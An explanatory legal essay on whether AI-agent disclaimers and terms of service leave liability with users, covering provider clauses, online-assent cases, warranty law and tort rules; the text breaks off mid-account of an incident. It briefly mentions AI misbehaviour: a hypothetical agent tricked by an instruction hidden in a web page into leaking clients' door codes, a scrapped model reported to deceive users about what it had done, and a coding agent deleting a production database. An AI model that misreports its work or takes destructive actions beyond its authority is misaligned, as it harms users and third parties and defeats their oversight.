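# Do disclaimers shift responsibility for autonomous agents' actions onto users?

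## What agent disclaimers say and which laws they meet

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out several steps towards a goal, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, without a person choosing each step. The companies that offer agents (providers) attach statements meant to leave the risk with the user, the person or business that sets the agent to work. These statements, called disclaimers here, include contract terms and on-screen warnings. Whether they leave the risk with the user depends on contract law, the law of accidents and defective products, and whether people can do the checking expected of them.

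Suppose the owner of a small cleaning firm gives an agent access to the firm's email and payment card. On Friday evening she asks it to reorder supplies and answer routine messages, then leaves for the weekend. On Saturday the agent orders 400 boxes of gloves instead of 40, which costs the firm an extra $3,600. On Sunday it emails a list of clients' addresses and door codes to a stranger who claims to be a supplier. A week later a burglar uses the list to steal $9,000 worth of goods from a client's flat. Neither the owner nor anyone at the provider chose these actions. Does the provider's disclaimer mean she must pay for both losses?

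Agents on sale in 2026 already do work of this kind. OpenAI says its agents, called dots, can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The news report *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) says that when the journalist Casey Newton tried a dot, it turned down a radio show that clashed with his schedule, answered questions from a bookkeeper and helped to fill in an insurance broker's document after finding the lease. Several of those tasks involve people who have no OpenAI account.

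### The devices and their wording

A responsibility clause is a contract term that makes the user answerable for the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective 8 October 2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", defined as things the service does on the user's behalf, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". The clause is broad because "all" includes steps the user never foresaw. But the definition also describes Actions as based on the user's inputs, which leaves some room for argument. If an agent obeyed an instruction that a stranger had hidden in a web page, the user could argue that the resulting step came from the stranger's input. Anthropic could reply that the user's request sent the agent to the page.

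Under the same terms, the user accepts that Actions may not be "error free or operate as you intended" and should not rely on them "without independently confirming their accuracy". This duty to check is sensible for a written answer, which a reader can verify before using it. It fits actions badly, because once an agent has sent the email with the door codes, checking it is too late to stop it.

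Anthropic also provides its services, outputs and Actions "as is" and "as available", without warranties of any kind. A warranty is a promise about quality. In many sales, the law implies basic warranties, such as that goods will be fit for their ordinary purpose, unless the seller validly excludes them. A user who accepts Anthropic's disclaimer gives up the complaint that the agent was worse than promised. A separate clause covers complaints that Anthropic was careless.

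That clause excludes Anthropic's liability for all damages, to the fullest extent the law permits. In case that exclusion fails, the clause also caps Anthropic's total liability to a user at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the six months before the loss arose. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120, and someone on a free plan $100. $120 would cover about 3% of an unwanted $3,600 order of gloves. The cap applies to all of a user's claims combined.

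Under the indemnity clause, users agree to repay Anthropic for liabilities and costs, including reasonable attorneys' fees, that arise from their "access to, use of, or alleged use of" the service or the Actions. This applies even if the user did nothing wrong, and the terms cap Anthropic's liability but not the user's. For a private person, this may be the most alarming clause, since the amount at stake depends on what a stranger claims.

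The 13 November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) includes a section specifically for agents, headed "Dots and Agentic Features". The section was absent from the 11 September version, according to the change log of ConductAtlas, a service that automatically captures companies' terms. It provides that the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give agents, and then states: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. This duty is more flexible than Anthropic's, since a user might reasonably check a calendar entry less closely than a bank transfer. It is also less certain, because nobody can be sure beforehand how much oversight a court would consider appropriate.

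OpenAI makes users responsible for purchases, requires "appropriate purchase guidance" and directs users to raise errors promptly with their bank or payment provider. The cleaning firm's owner would therefore contact her card company first. If her agent had placed the order through a third-party app, another section of the terms would also apply, which says she uses apps at her own risk. The terms exclude all warranties for beta features, as far as the law allows.

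X, the social network, reached a similar position by amending an older clause. In January 2026, its terms made users responsible for their use of the service and for content, including "inputs, prompts, outputs", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The terms effective 9 October 2026 extend that responsibility to "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf", according to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026). X says the change better reflects where responsibility lies. Alternatively, X may have doubted that wording about content would cover software making a purchase or sending a message unasked. X treats continued use after 9 October as acceptance, and ConductAtlas still listed the October version as current in mid-November.

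Warnings and approval prompts don't need to be contract terms. A warning informs the user of a danger. Google, for example, publishes a notice that its Gemini assistant can be inaccurate. Providers also write some contract terms in the style of a warning. OpenAI's terms, for example, include an instruction in capitals not to add or enable an app "UNLESS YOU KNOW AND TRUST" it. A warning on its own doesn't transfer liability by agreement, but the provider can later use it to argue that it had met its duty to inform or that the user knew of the danger and went ahead anyway.

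An approval prompt is a request that the user allow a particular action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's account of the model GPT-6 Astra describes "confirmation policies, which can require approval before consequential actions". A click on such a prompt is stronger evidence against the user than any general clause, because it ties a named person to a specific step at a specific time. But the evidence exists only where a prompt appeared, and "can require" means that this depends on the settings. It also matters how carefully people read the prompts they approve, which is an empirical question.

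### How typical the clauses are

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers read the documents independently, coded the clauses on ownership, responsibility, data and delegated use, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. Every provider had much the same terms, which give users rights over the tool's output and make them responsible for its correctness and legality.

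Beyond that bargain, the providers differed. Replit and Cursor used broad indemnities. OpenAI offered business customers an indemnity of its own against intellectual property claims, but withdrew it from customers who had disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Treude observes that under these documents, everything an agent does counts as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did alone. A programmer who accepted one suggested line therefore has the same contractual position as one whose agent rewrote a whole system overnight. Treude also notes that product interfaces rarely show these obligations, so a developer may see them only once, when creating an account.

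Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, took the position of a consumer in the EU. On 6 November 2025 they archived 21 documents for six chat services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT). Four annotators, two per service, read the documents using a codebook of 59 questions. They were paid to do this, yet their accounts often differed. In 57 cases one annotator reported something that the other had not, and in 29 more the two gave different answers. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms then settled each case with the two annotators.

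All six services made users liable for both inputs and outputs and accepted no liability for either. None promised any level of quality or offered guidance on how users might meet their responsibilities under the terms. Pandit and colleagues object that this separates liability from control. Users control only what they type, but the output also depends on the model and on hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request. For chat services, providers can fairly reply that only the user knows what the output is for and can decline to use it. That reply is much weaker for agents, because an agent can act on its output immediately.

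Both studies have limits. Treude chose tools with publicly accessible documents, did not aim for full coverage and offers no legal interpretation. One of the 14 documents is a service level agreement from 2023. Pandit and colleagues left out business terms, advertising and on-screen notices, and no court has yet tested their argument that some clauses are "potentially unfair" under EU law. Terms also vary by region, which may explain why they found explicit "as is" wording in every service's terms except Google's, while a survey by the Loyal Agents project reports such wording in Google's general terms.

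Loyal Agents, which proposes that AI agents should come with duties of loyalty and care, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of 19 April 2026. It sorted terms by whether they expressly denied such duties, accepted them, were largely silent, or shifted risk to the user without mentioning them. All four products fell into the last group, which the project calls "implicit risk allocation", and paying for a subscription did not materially change the result. The liability caps were all of a similar size. Google capped its liability at the greater of $200 and twelve months' fees, and xAI, Grok's developer, at the greater of $100 and the fees paid.

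The terms for business customers are blunter. OpenAI's business agreement states that the company and the customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors", and xAI's enterprise terms have a similar clause. In law, an agent acts for someone else and owes them loyalty, so such a clause is meant to prevent customers from claiming that the provider owed them that duty. Loyal Agents found no equivalent in the consumer terms. It presents its survey as a snapshot of the terms on a particular date, and adds that a company building an agent on one of these models could accept duties that the model's developer has not. All three studies also predate OpenAI's section on dots and X's October wording. The terms they cover were written mostly for assistants that answer questions, and the newer clauses apply the same allocation of responsibility to software that acts.

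### How providers advertise the same products

OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026, within weeks of adding the section that makes users responsible for them. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes dots as always-on agents that keep working on projects while the user is away. Each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. Part of the appeal is that dots act unprompted. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026) relays that they can "proactively" use a computer to research, draft documents and write software. OpenAI had launched a similar agent, ChatGPT Work, in July. It can spend hours on a project and continue when the user is away from computer and phone, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*.

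A user who leaves an agent to work unwatched will find it hard to review its actions and communications. OpenAI can reasonably respond that the user can still oversee the agent at several points, by setting spending limits before leaving, answering prompts on a phone (dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge notes) and looking over the results on returning. That works well for a draft report but badly for a message already sent or a payment that the seller will not refund, which are the cases in which anyone would invoke the responsibility clause.

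Users who check an agent's work afterwards also rely partly on the agent's own account of what it did. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that just before launching Dots, OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched instead on GPT-6 Astra, which the company calls much better aligned. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that extra confirmation and automated review improved the result further. This shows that the provider has ways of preventing errors that no user has, and a court deciding who acted carelessly could find that relevant.

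The gap between what a company promised and what its policy said was widest for Grok. In October 2026, Elon Musk said the company would cover the cost if its agent bought the wrong thing. *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), published by the technology site RedUSERS, notes that Musk gave no details and that the company's policy places responsibility on the user. The company, now called SpaceXSI, had updated its consumer terms on 12 October, three days before that report. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) form an agreement with anyone who uses the service.

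Providers may also earn more when their agents buy more. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund its free agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions. None of this voids a disclaimer, but consumer law takes account of what a company told people before they signed up. Pandit and colleagues recommend that researchers compare the abilities providers imply in their marketing with the blanket disclaimers in their terms.

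### Contract, tort and the three relationships

An agent is not a legal person, so it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Any loss it causes therefore stays with the victim or falls on another person or company, and two bodies of law determine who bears it.

Contract law enforces promises. Its duties bind the parties to an agreement, who can shape those duties within limits. Tort law covers civil wrongs outside contract and imposes duties on people who never agreed to them, such as a driver's duty to take care around pedestrians.

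The main distinction in tort is between negligence and strict liability. A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. In the burglary case, the client might argue that the provider released an agent that it knew a stranger could easily trick, or that the owner should never have given an agent access to the door codes. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Its most important form here is liability for defective products, where the claimant must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. Whether an AI agent counts as a product for this purpose is contested.

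Anthropic's exclusion of damages applies to claims "based in contract, tort (including negligence), strict liability, or other theory". If it covered only breach of contract, a claimant could still sue in tort or strict liability.

Often more than one person is to blame for a loss, and the law of shared fault then divides it between them. Most US states reduce a claimant's award by the claimant's own share of the blame, but they differ over claimants who bear most of it. If an agent ruined $10,000 worth of a user's property and a jury put 60% of the fault on the user, the user would still recover $4,000 in California, whose law governs Anthropic's terms. The same user would recover nothing in Texas, whose law X chooses for most users outside Europe, because Texas bars claimants who bear more than half of the responsibility. English law also reduces the award in proportion to the claimant's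 share of the blame. A disclaimer can therefore help a provider even where a court refuses to enforce its exclusion of liability, because the provider can point to its instruction to review the agent's work and argue that a user who ignored it deserves a larger share of the blame.

A clause's effect depends on who is suing whom. Each type of clause is most likely to work between provider and user, because they have a contract. The owner's complaint about the gloves is a dispute of this kind. She would need a rule of law that overrides the responsibility clause, the warranty disclaimer, the exclusion and the cap.

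A disclaimer in the provider's contract does not normally take away the rights of third parties, meaning people harmed by the agent who have no contract with the provider. The burgled client accepted no terms, so the client can sue the provider in tort as if the disclaimer did not exist, but would still have to prove negligence or a defect to win. The same holds when a business uses an agent to deal with its own customers. The business is the provider's user, and its customers may have agreed to the business's terms without agreeing to the provider's.

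The provider's terms have little bearing on a dispute between the user and a third party. The owner promised the provider that she would take responsibility for the agent's actions, and the client ordinarily cannot sue on a promise made to someone else. The client needs a separate ground, such as the owner's own carelessness or the cleaning contract. The owner also cannot defend herself against the client by showing that the provider's software made the mistake and that she never approved the email.

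Suppose the owner pays $20 a month under terms like Anthropic's, and the client could win the full $9,000 from either the owner or the provider. If the client sues the owner, she pays and can then recover at most $120 from the provider because of the cap. If the client sues the provider instead, the provider pays and then claims the money back from the owner under the indemnity. Either way, the owner bears nearly all of the loss if every clause is valid and she is solvent. But if a court refuses to enforce the indemnity, or the owner has no money, a provider that the client has sued must bear the $9,000 itself, even though the owner must still pay for the gloves under the same contract.

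## Whether the user agreed to the terms

Those clauses bind the cleaning firm's owner only if she agreed to them. To decide whether she did, a US court will ask whether a reasonably careful person in her position would have noticed that terms applied, and whether she then did something that such a person would take as agreement. The court will not consider what she was actually thinking, so if both are true, the contract binds her even if she never opened it, just as a signed lease binds a tenant who didn't read it.

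Many leading AI companies are based in California, so rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, matter a great deal. The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) applies a two-part test. The website must give "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms, and the user must take some action, such as clicking a button, that "unambiguously manifests" assent. A company seeking to enforce its arbitration clause must prove that an agreement exists.

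### What the screen has to show

Courts routinely enforce clickwrap, where the user ticks a box or presses a button labelled "I agree". Scrollwrap, which makes the user scroll through the whole text before agreeing, gives even stronger notice. Courts consistently refuse to enforce browsewrap, where the site merely links to terms that say anyone who uses the site has accepted them. With sign-in wrap, a line on the sign-up screen warns that signing up means accepting the linked terms, but the user doesn't have to open the link or tick anything. The hard cases are about sign-in wrap, and their outcome depends on the design of the screen.

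The classic example of browsewrap failing is *Specht v. Netscape*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 2002. Netscape offered a free program, SmartDownload, on a page with a "download" button, and users saw the link to the licence only if they scrolled past the button. The court held that clicking "download" in those circumstances was not agreement to arbitrate. According to Quimbee's *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp*, the same people had agreed to the licence for another Netscape program, Communicator, so they had a contract for that program but not for SmartDownload.

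In 2017 the same court reached the opposite result in *Meyer v. Uber*. The Uber app's payment screen showed little besides fields for card details and buttons for registering. Below the buttons was a notice that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms of service, with a blue, underlined link to them. The whole screen was visible without scrolling. The customer said he had not seen the notice, but the court held that a reasonable smartphone user would have, and that pressing "Register" with that notice on the screen counted as agreeing to the terms.

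In *Berman v. Freedom Financial*, a 2022 Ninth Circuit case, the website failed both parts of the test. The notice was in tiny grey type that the court found barely legible, and the underlined link was the same grey. The text read "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions", but nothing told users that clicking the "This is correct, Continue!" button would count as agreeing. The court said the company could easily have fixed this second defect by adding a line to explain what clicking the button meant.

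ClassPass showed Katherine Chabolla three notices about its terms when she bought a trial gym subscription in January 2020, but a majority of the court held that she had not agreed to arbitrate because "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". The first notice mentioned the "Continue" button, but it was in small grey type beneath a separate option to sign up with Facebook, where someone entering an email address had no reason to look. The second read "By signing up you agree", but the only button was "Continue". The third put "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labelled "Redeem now", close to a question about gift cards.

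Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought three notices and three clicks were ample, and warned that the decision would force companies to change designs the court had previously approved. Less than two months later the court followed *Chabolla* in a case against the question-answering site JustAnswer. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* reports that one judge there urged colleagues to adopt a "more sensical approach". The dissenters have a point about predictability. In 2026 a court held another customer, Blackburn, to ClassPass's terms because she had used a different sign-up screen. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that her screen set the terms apart in bold, underlined type, under a heading that made clear the user was signing up.

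### Rulings on AI providers' own terms

Grok's terms failed this test twice in *Skaggs v. X.AI* in 2026. A user alleged that Grok had passed private queries to third parties, and the company tried to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. The sign-up screen had four buttons for different ways of registering, then the line "Already have an account? Sign in", then empty space, and at the very bottom a grey notice with white links. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*, the judge accepted that someone who chose to open an account and used it repeatedly should expect some terms to apply, but found that a new user would stop reading at a line meant for people who already had accounts. A second notice on the chat screen ("By messaging Grok, you agree") also failed because it was far below the box where people type.

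On 22 October another judge adopted that reasoning in *Rose v. X.AI*, a subscriber's complaint about automatic renewals, and refused to send the case to arbitration. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that the subscriber, Devin Rose, picked "Sign up with email", the second of the four buttons, and then "had no reason to continue reading".

Neither ruling concerned a disclaimer, but a responsibility clause or liability cap in the same document depends on the same notice, so a user who never accepted the arbitration clause has a strong argument that the cap doesn't apply either. ChatGPT's terms may be open to a similar challenge. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit on a privacy suit filed in May 2026, points out that a visitor can send a message without reading the line on ChatGPT's homepage that treats messaging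 as agreement.

The defence that a user never agreed to the terms helps only people who signed up through a weak screen, and it fails if they admit that they saw the terms. In June 2026, a New York court enforced xAI's choice of Texas courts against Ashley St. Clair, who had admitted seeing the terms, in her suit over sexualised images made with Grok. xAI has since pursued her in Texas for breaching the terms by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Providers can also quickly fix a weak screen by adding a tick box. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, writes in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* that the changes Grok needs would be "trivially easy to implement".

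### Terms that change and features that arrive later

A user who validly accepted the terms in 2024 may now face different ones. In principle, changing a contract requires notice and assent, as making one does, but providers often count continued use as assent, as X did with its October terms. Goldman told KQED in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* that courts are "inconsistent on this issue". The article covers a suit by four people over sexualised images that Grok had allegedly made of them. Musk's AI company said that three of them, who had X accounts, had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using X. The plaintiffs' lawyers objected that some revisions came during the lawsuit, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*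 reports that the judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas.

How a company announces a change to its terms matters. X won an earlier case, *Doe v. X Corp.*, after displaying a banner about its new terms for a month. But in *Trimble v. Entrata*, a federal appeals court refused in August 2026 to enforce an arbitration clause even though tenants had ticked a box to accept it. The company had reserved the right to change the terms without notice and to bind tenants to the latest version each time they visited its site. Over a dissent, the court held that under Maryland law, a promise to arbitrate that the company could drop at will was not a real promise.

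Agents make continued use even weaker evidence of consent. Suppose the cleaning firm's owner schedules an agent to sort her email every night. The agent keeps using the service after the terms change, whether or not she has opened the notice. If she didn't know about the change, the agent's activity isn't evidence that she agreed to it, though the provider could argue that she chose to leave the agent running. The provider could avoid this dispute by pausing the agent until she presses "I agree".

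The product may also change while the terms stay the same. If the owner accepted responsibility for "use of the service" when the service only answered questions, it is unclear whether she also accepted responsibility for an agent that sends her clients' door codes to a stranger. The provider would argue that "service" includes later features and that she chose to turn this one on. She would reply that sending an email is the agent's act rather than her use, and that courts usually read unclear wording against the company that wrote it. She could also cite the new clauses that OpenAI and X wrote for software that acts as evidence that the older wording didn't cover it, though a company may rewrite a clause only to make it clearer.

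Courts already have to apply old contracts to new technology. The law firm Proskauer describes a suit in which the legal publisher Fastcase alleges that a company trained a commercial AI product on data licensed under a 2021 agreement, signed before most people had heard of generative AI. Providers of agents can best protect themselves by naming the new risk on a screen that appears when the user first turns the feature on.

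### When the agent clicks "I agree"

An agent that opens an account with a glove supplier will probably have to accept that supplier's terms too, and may tick the box itself. Under US statutes on electronic commerce, this could bind the owner. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the resulting terms. But its drafters finished it in 1999 with much simpler programs in mind, and the supplier must still show that the agent's action counts as the owner's.

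The two-part test fits this situation badly because it was built around what a person would notice. An agent reading a page's code can detect pale grey type at the bottom as easily as a headline, so the terms may be fully disclosed to the software while its owner has had no notice of them. A supplier would argue that an owner who uses an agent to shop cannot then disown the boxes it ticks. That argument is persuasive for ordinary delivery terms, which anyone placing an order would expect, but less so for a clause that waives her right to sue.

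Her responsibility clause could cover accepting terms, but it does not settle whether she agreed to them, because the supplier is not a party to it. Melcher, Culp and Harned warn developers in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that the user may not be bound, in which case a website may block the agent or try to hold the developer liable for unauthorised access. They suggest that an agent pause and show the user the terms, or at least keep a record of what it accepted. A record made afterwards helps the user find out what happened, but it can't supply consent that was missing at the time.

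### Why unread terms bind at all

Very few people read online terms, and judges know it. The usual defence of enforcing them anyway is that a company with millions of customers cannot negotiate with each one. Excusing people who didn't read the terms would also let them take the benefit of a contract and escape its burdens after a loss, leaving careful readers worse off than careless ones. In *Hill v. Gateway 2000* (1997), a case about terms packed in a computer's box, Judge Frank Easterbrook observed that nobody expects cashiers to read legal documents aloud before ringing up a sale. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had offered a more limited defence in 1960, arguing that customers actually agree to the few terms they discuss and give a general assent to the rest so long as these are not unreasonable.

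In *Boilerplate* (2013), Margaret Jane Radin rejects the premise that accepting such terms is consent. She argues that calling it consent makes the word meaningless and lets companies replace rights that legislatures created with their own rules. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider criticize disclosure itself. They argue that people face far too many documents to read and understand, so clearer documents will not solve this. Their argument is a problem for the *Chabolla* line of cases, because a more conspicuous link makes it fairer to say that the user had a chance to read the terms, but hardly anyone will read them.

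Kim's *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents* applies the objection directly to agents, arguing that companies are using fine print to decide who pays before courts and legislators have done so. Kim would let companies keep terms that assert their own property rights, such as codes of conduct for using a product, and would apply those terms when users are harmed. Kim puts terms that take away the other party's existing rights in a separate category. Companies would be strictly liable for harm to third parties.

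The practical defence is a convincing argument for having standard terms, but a much less convincing one for their content. A provider needs one set of rules for everybody, but that doesn't mean the rules must include a $100 cap. Llewellyn's version comes closest to a workable compromise. It moves the dispute from whether the user clicked to whether the term is reasonable, which is a question for the law on unconscionable and unfair terms.

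### Arbitration and class waivers

Often no court decides the dispute. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker, and a class waiver stops users from suing as a group. ChatGPT's terms contain both, and SpaceXSI's consumer terms have a class waiver. According to ConductAtlas, one version of OpenAI's clause covers claims "regardless of when the claim arose", which would include disputes that predate the clause. US courts have generally enforced such clauses since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which the Supreme Court overrode a California rule against many class waivers. Under English law, by contrast, an arbitration clause cannot bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less.

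For small losses, the waiver usually determines whether anyone sues. Rose says Grok's maker charged him $30 a month for three months he did not want. No lawyer would take on a technology company over $90, but 100,000 subscribers with the same complaint would have $9 million at stake. The waiver's effect on claims over agent errors is more mixed. A fault that hit thousands of users in the same way would suit a class action, but the owner's loss over 400 boxes of gloves would be hard to combine with anyone else's even without a waiver. She might do quite well in arbitration, which can be quicker and cheaper than court, and an arbitrator could refuse to apply the cap. But the result would probably be confidential and would set no precedent for other users.

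Many contracts also include a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement is valid. Under the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson*, as Courthouse News explains, a court must enforce that clause unless the claimant challenges it specifically. In December 2025 a California federal court applied this rule to a child who had used the game Coin Master. US law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) reports that the child had rejected "all contracts" with the company but had not singled out the delegation clause, so the court left the arbitrator to decide whether the arbitration agreement was valid.

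Many of the rulings on AI terms are about where a case will be heard, partly because a judge must decide whether a contract exists before sending anyone to arbitration. If one does, the judge may never rule on the liability cap. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee in September, a mother suing Character.AI over harm to her son said the company had forced the family into arbitration under a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15, with liability capped at $100. She said that when the family began an arbitration to have the contract declared void, the company refused to take part.

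## Which losses an accepted clause can leave with the user

If the terms do bind the cleaning firm's owner, a judge or arbitrator must decide what each clause can lawfully do. In the US, a provider can leave most financial losses with a user who accepted them, especially if the user is a business. It has much less freedom to do this for physical injury, or for harm it caused deliberately or through extreme carelessness.

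### Warranties and remedies in US law

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, governs sales of goods. Goods sold by merchants carry an implied warranty of merchantability, meaning that they are fit for ordinary use, but section 2-316 lets the seller disclaim it. A written disclaimer must mention merchantability and be conspicuous, though phrases such as "as is" usually work too. Anthropic's disclaimer mentions merchantability and uses capital letters, which Anthropic tells users are there "to make sure that you see it". Anthropic also concedes that some jurisdictions don't allow such disclaimers. Massachusetts, for example, does not let sellers disclaim implied warranties on consumer goods.

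Specific promises, called express warranties, are harder to disclaim. If a provider advertises that its agent always asks before paying, and that promise is part of the deal, a general "as is" clause can't cancel it. Vague praise such as "the most helpful agent ever" creates no warranty. The provider's best defence is a clause stating that the written terms are the whole agreement, which can keep earlier statements out of the case.

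Section 2-719 covers remedies, meaning what the buyer gets if the seller breaks a promise that is still in force. The seller may limit the buyer to a refund or a repair. If that remedy "fails of its essential purpose", for instance because the seller never manages to repair the product, the buyer regains the ordinary remedies. The seller may also exclude consequential damages, which are losses that follow from the buyer's own circumstances, such as profits lost while a system is down. This exclusion is valid unless it is unconscionable, or grossly unfair. The law presumes that an exclusion is unconscionable if it covers personal injury from consumer goods, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses.

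So if an agent-controlled kitchen robot burned its owner, the seller would have to justify the exclusion, whereas the cleaning firm's owner would have to challenge it herself, and the precedents are not encouraging. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a construction company submitted a bid that was $1.95 million too low because of a fault in Timberline's bidding software. Timberline already knew about the fault and had sent some other customers a corrected version. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced a clause that limited the construction company's recovery to the licence fee.

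Article 2 may not cover agents. Courts have often treated software on a disc, and sometimes downloaded software, as goods. But an agent that runs on the provider's servers gives the user only access, which many courts treat as a service. When a deal mixes goods and services, courts ask which part predominates. For services, they apply ordinary contract law, sometimes borrowing from Article 2. Ordinary contract law implies fewer promises about quality and, like Article 2, generally enforces caps on liability. A user who shows that an agent is a service may therefore lose the implied warranty and the presumption about injury, and gain little.

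### Clauses that courts refuse to enforce

Before they call a term unconscionable, courts usually look for unfairness both in how the contract was made, for example through a form the user had no chance to negotiate, and in what the term does. California courts use a sliding scale, so the harsher the term, the less unfairness they need to find in how the contract was made.

Providers have a serious argument for capping liability at $120 however large the loss, though such a cap looks harsh. A user with a $20 subscription can put an agent in charge of transactions worth thousands of times that, and the provider doesn't know in advance which users will. Unlimited liability would make the product much more expensive for everyone, including people who only want help with their calendar. Courts also judge fairness as of the date of the contract, so an unexpectedly large loss does not make a cap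 unconscionable.

Businesses do sometimes defeat these clauses in court. In *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company bought a tomato-sorting machine that couldn't keep up with the harvest. A California appeals court refused to enforce both the warranty disclaimer and the exclusion of consequential damages, largely because the seller knew what the machine could do and the farmers did not. The owner could make the same argument about an agent, since only the provider has test results showing how often it misreads a quantity. But Mortenson lost to Timberline even though it could have made much the same argument.

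A separate line of cases rests on public policy. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), a hospital run by the University of California required a patient to sign away any claim for negligence before it would admit him. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid and listed six signs that such a release harms the public interest:

- the business is of a type suited to public regulation;
- it provides a service of great importance, often a practical necessity;
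- it offers that service to any member of the public who qualifies;
- it has a decisive bargaining advantage because people need the service;
- it uses a standard form with no option to pay more for protection against negligence;
- it has the customer, or the customer's property, under its control.

A release doesn't need to show all six. An agent provider serves the general public on a standard form, doesn't let customers pay more for better protection, and operates software that controls the user's email and payment card. Necessity is the hardest to show, because the owner could order her own gloves. Courts have enforced many releases for gyms and ski slopes, reasoning that people can do without them. If employers or banks begin to expect customers to deal with them through agents, the argument will get stronger, but it will still apply better to an injured patient than to a firm that lost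 money.

The most reliable limit on these clauses is the provider's degree of fault. Most states refuse to enforce a clause that excuses intentional harm, and many also refuse to excuse gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. California's Supreme Court refused to excuse gross negligence in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a disabled girl drowned at a city camp. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), it held that a company can't cap its damages for wilful injury either. Texas courts disagree about gross negligence. A provider that knowingly launched a model as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped, would have trouble relying on its damages cap in California.

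### Why tort law often leads back to the contract

A user with a weak contract claim will naturally try negligence instead, but the economic loss rule often blocks negligence claims for financial losses. The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which companies that had chartered four supertankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines for repair costs and lost income after the turbines failed, damaging only themselves. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in negligence or strict liability to prevent a product from damaging itself. It was concerned that tort law would otherwise overwhelm contract law.

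The Court reasoned that a commercial buyer can bargain for a better warranty or buy insurance, and that warranties are meant to cover a product's failure to work as hoped. *East River* was a maritime case and does not bind state courts on state law, but most states apply some version of the rule. This reasoning suits a shipping company better than someone who clicked "I agree" on a $20 subscription, though courts often apply the rule to consumers too.

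The owner's extra $3,600 for gloves is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss without injury to a person or damage to other property. If she sued the provider for carelessness, a court would probably limit her to a claim under her contract, with its $120 cap. This rule doesn't protect a provider whose product injures someone or damages other property, and many states make an exception for fraud. Courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. Some buyers also have a statutory right to reverse mistaken electronic orders, and no disclaimer can remove that right, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025).

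### The PocketOS deletion

That disagreement would matter in a dispute over what happened to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live records those firms relied on. The agent was Cursor (now called Grok Build), made by Anysphere and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

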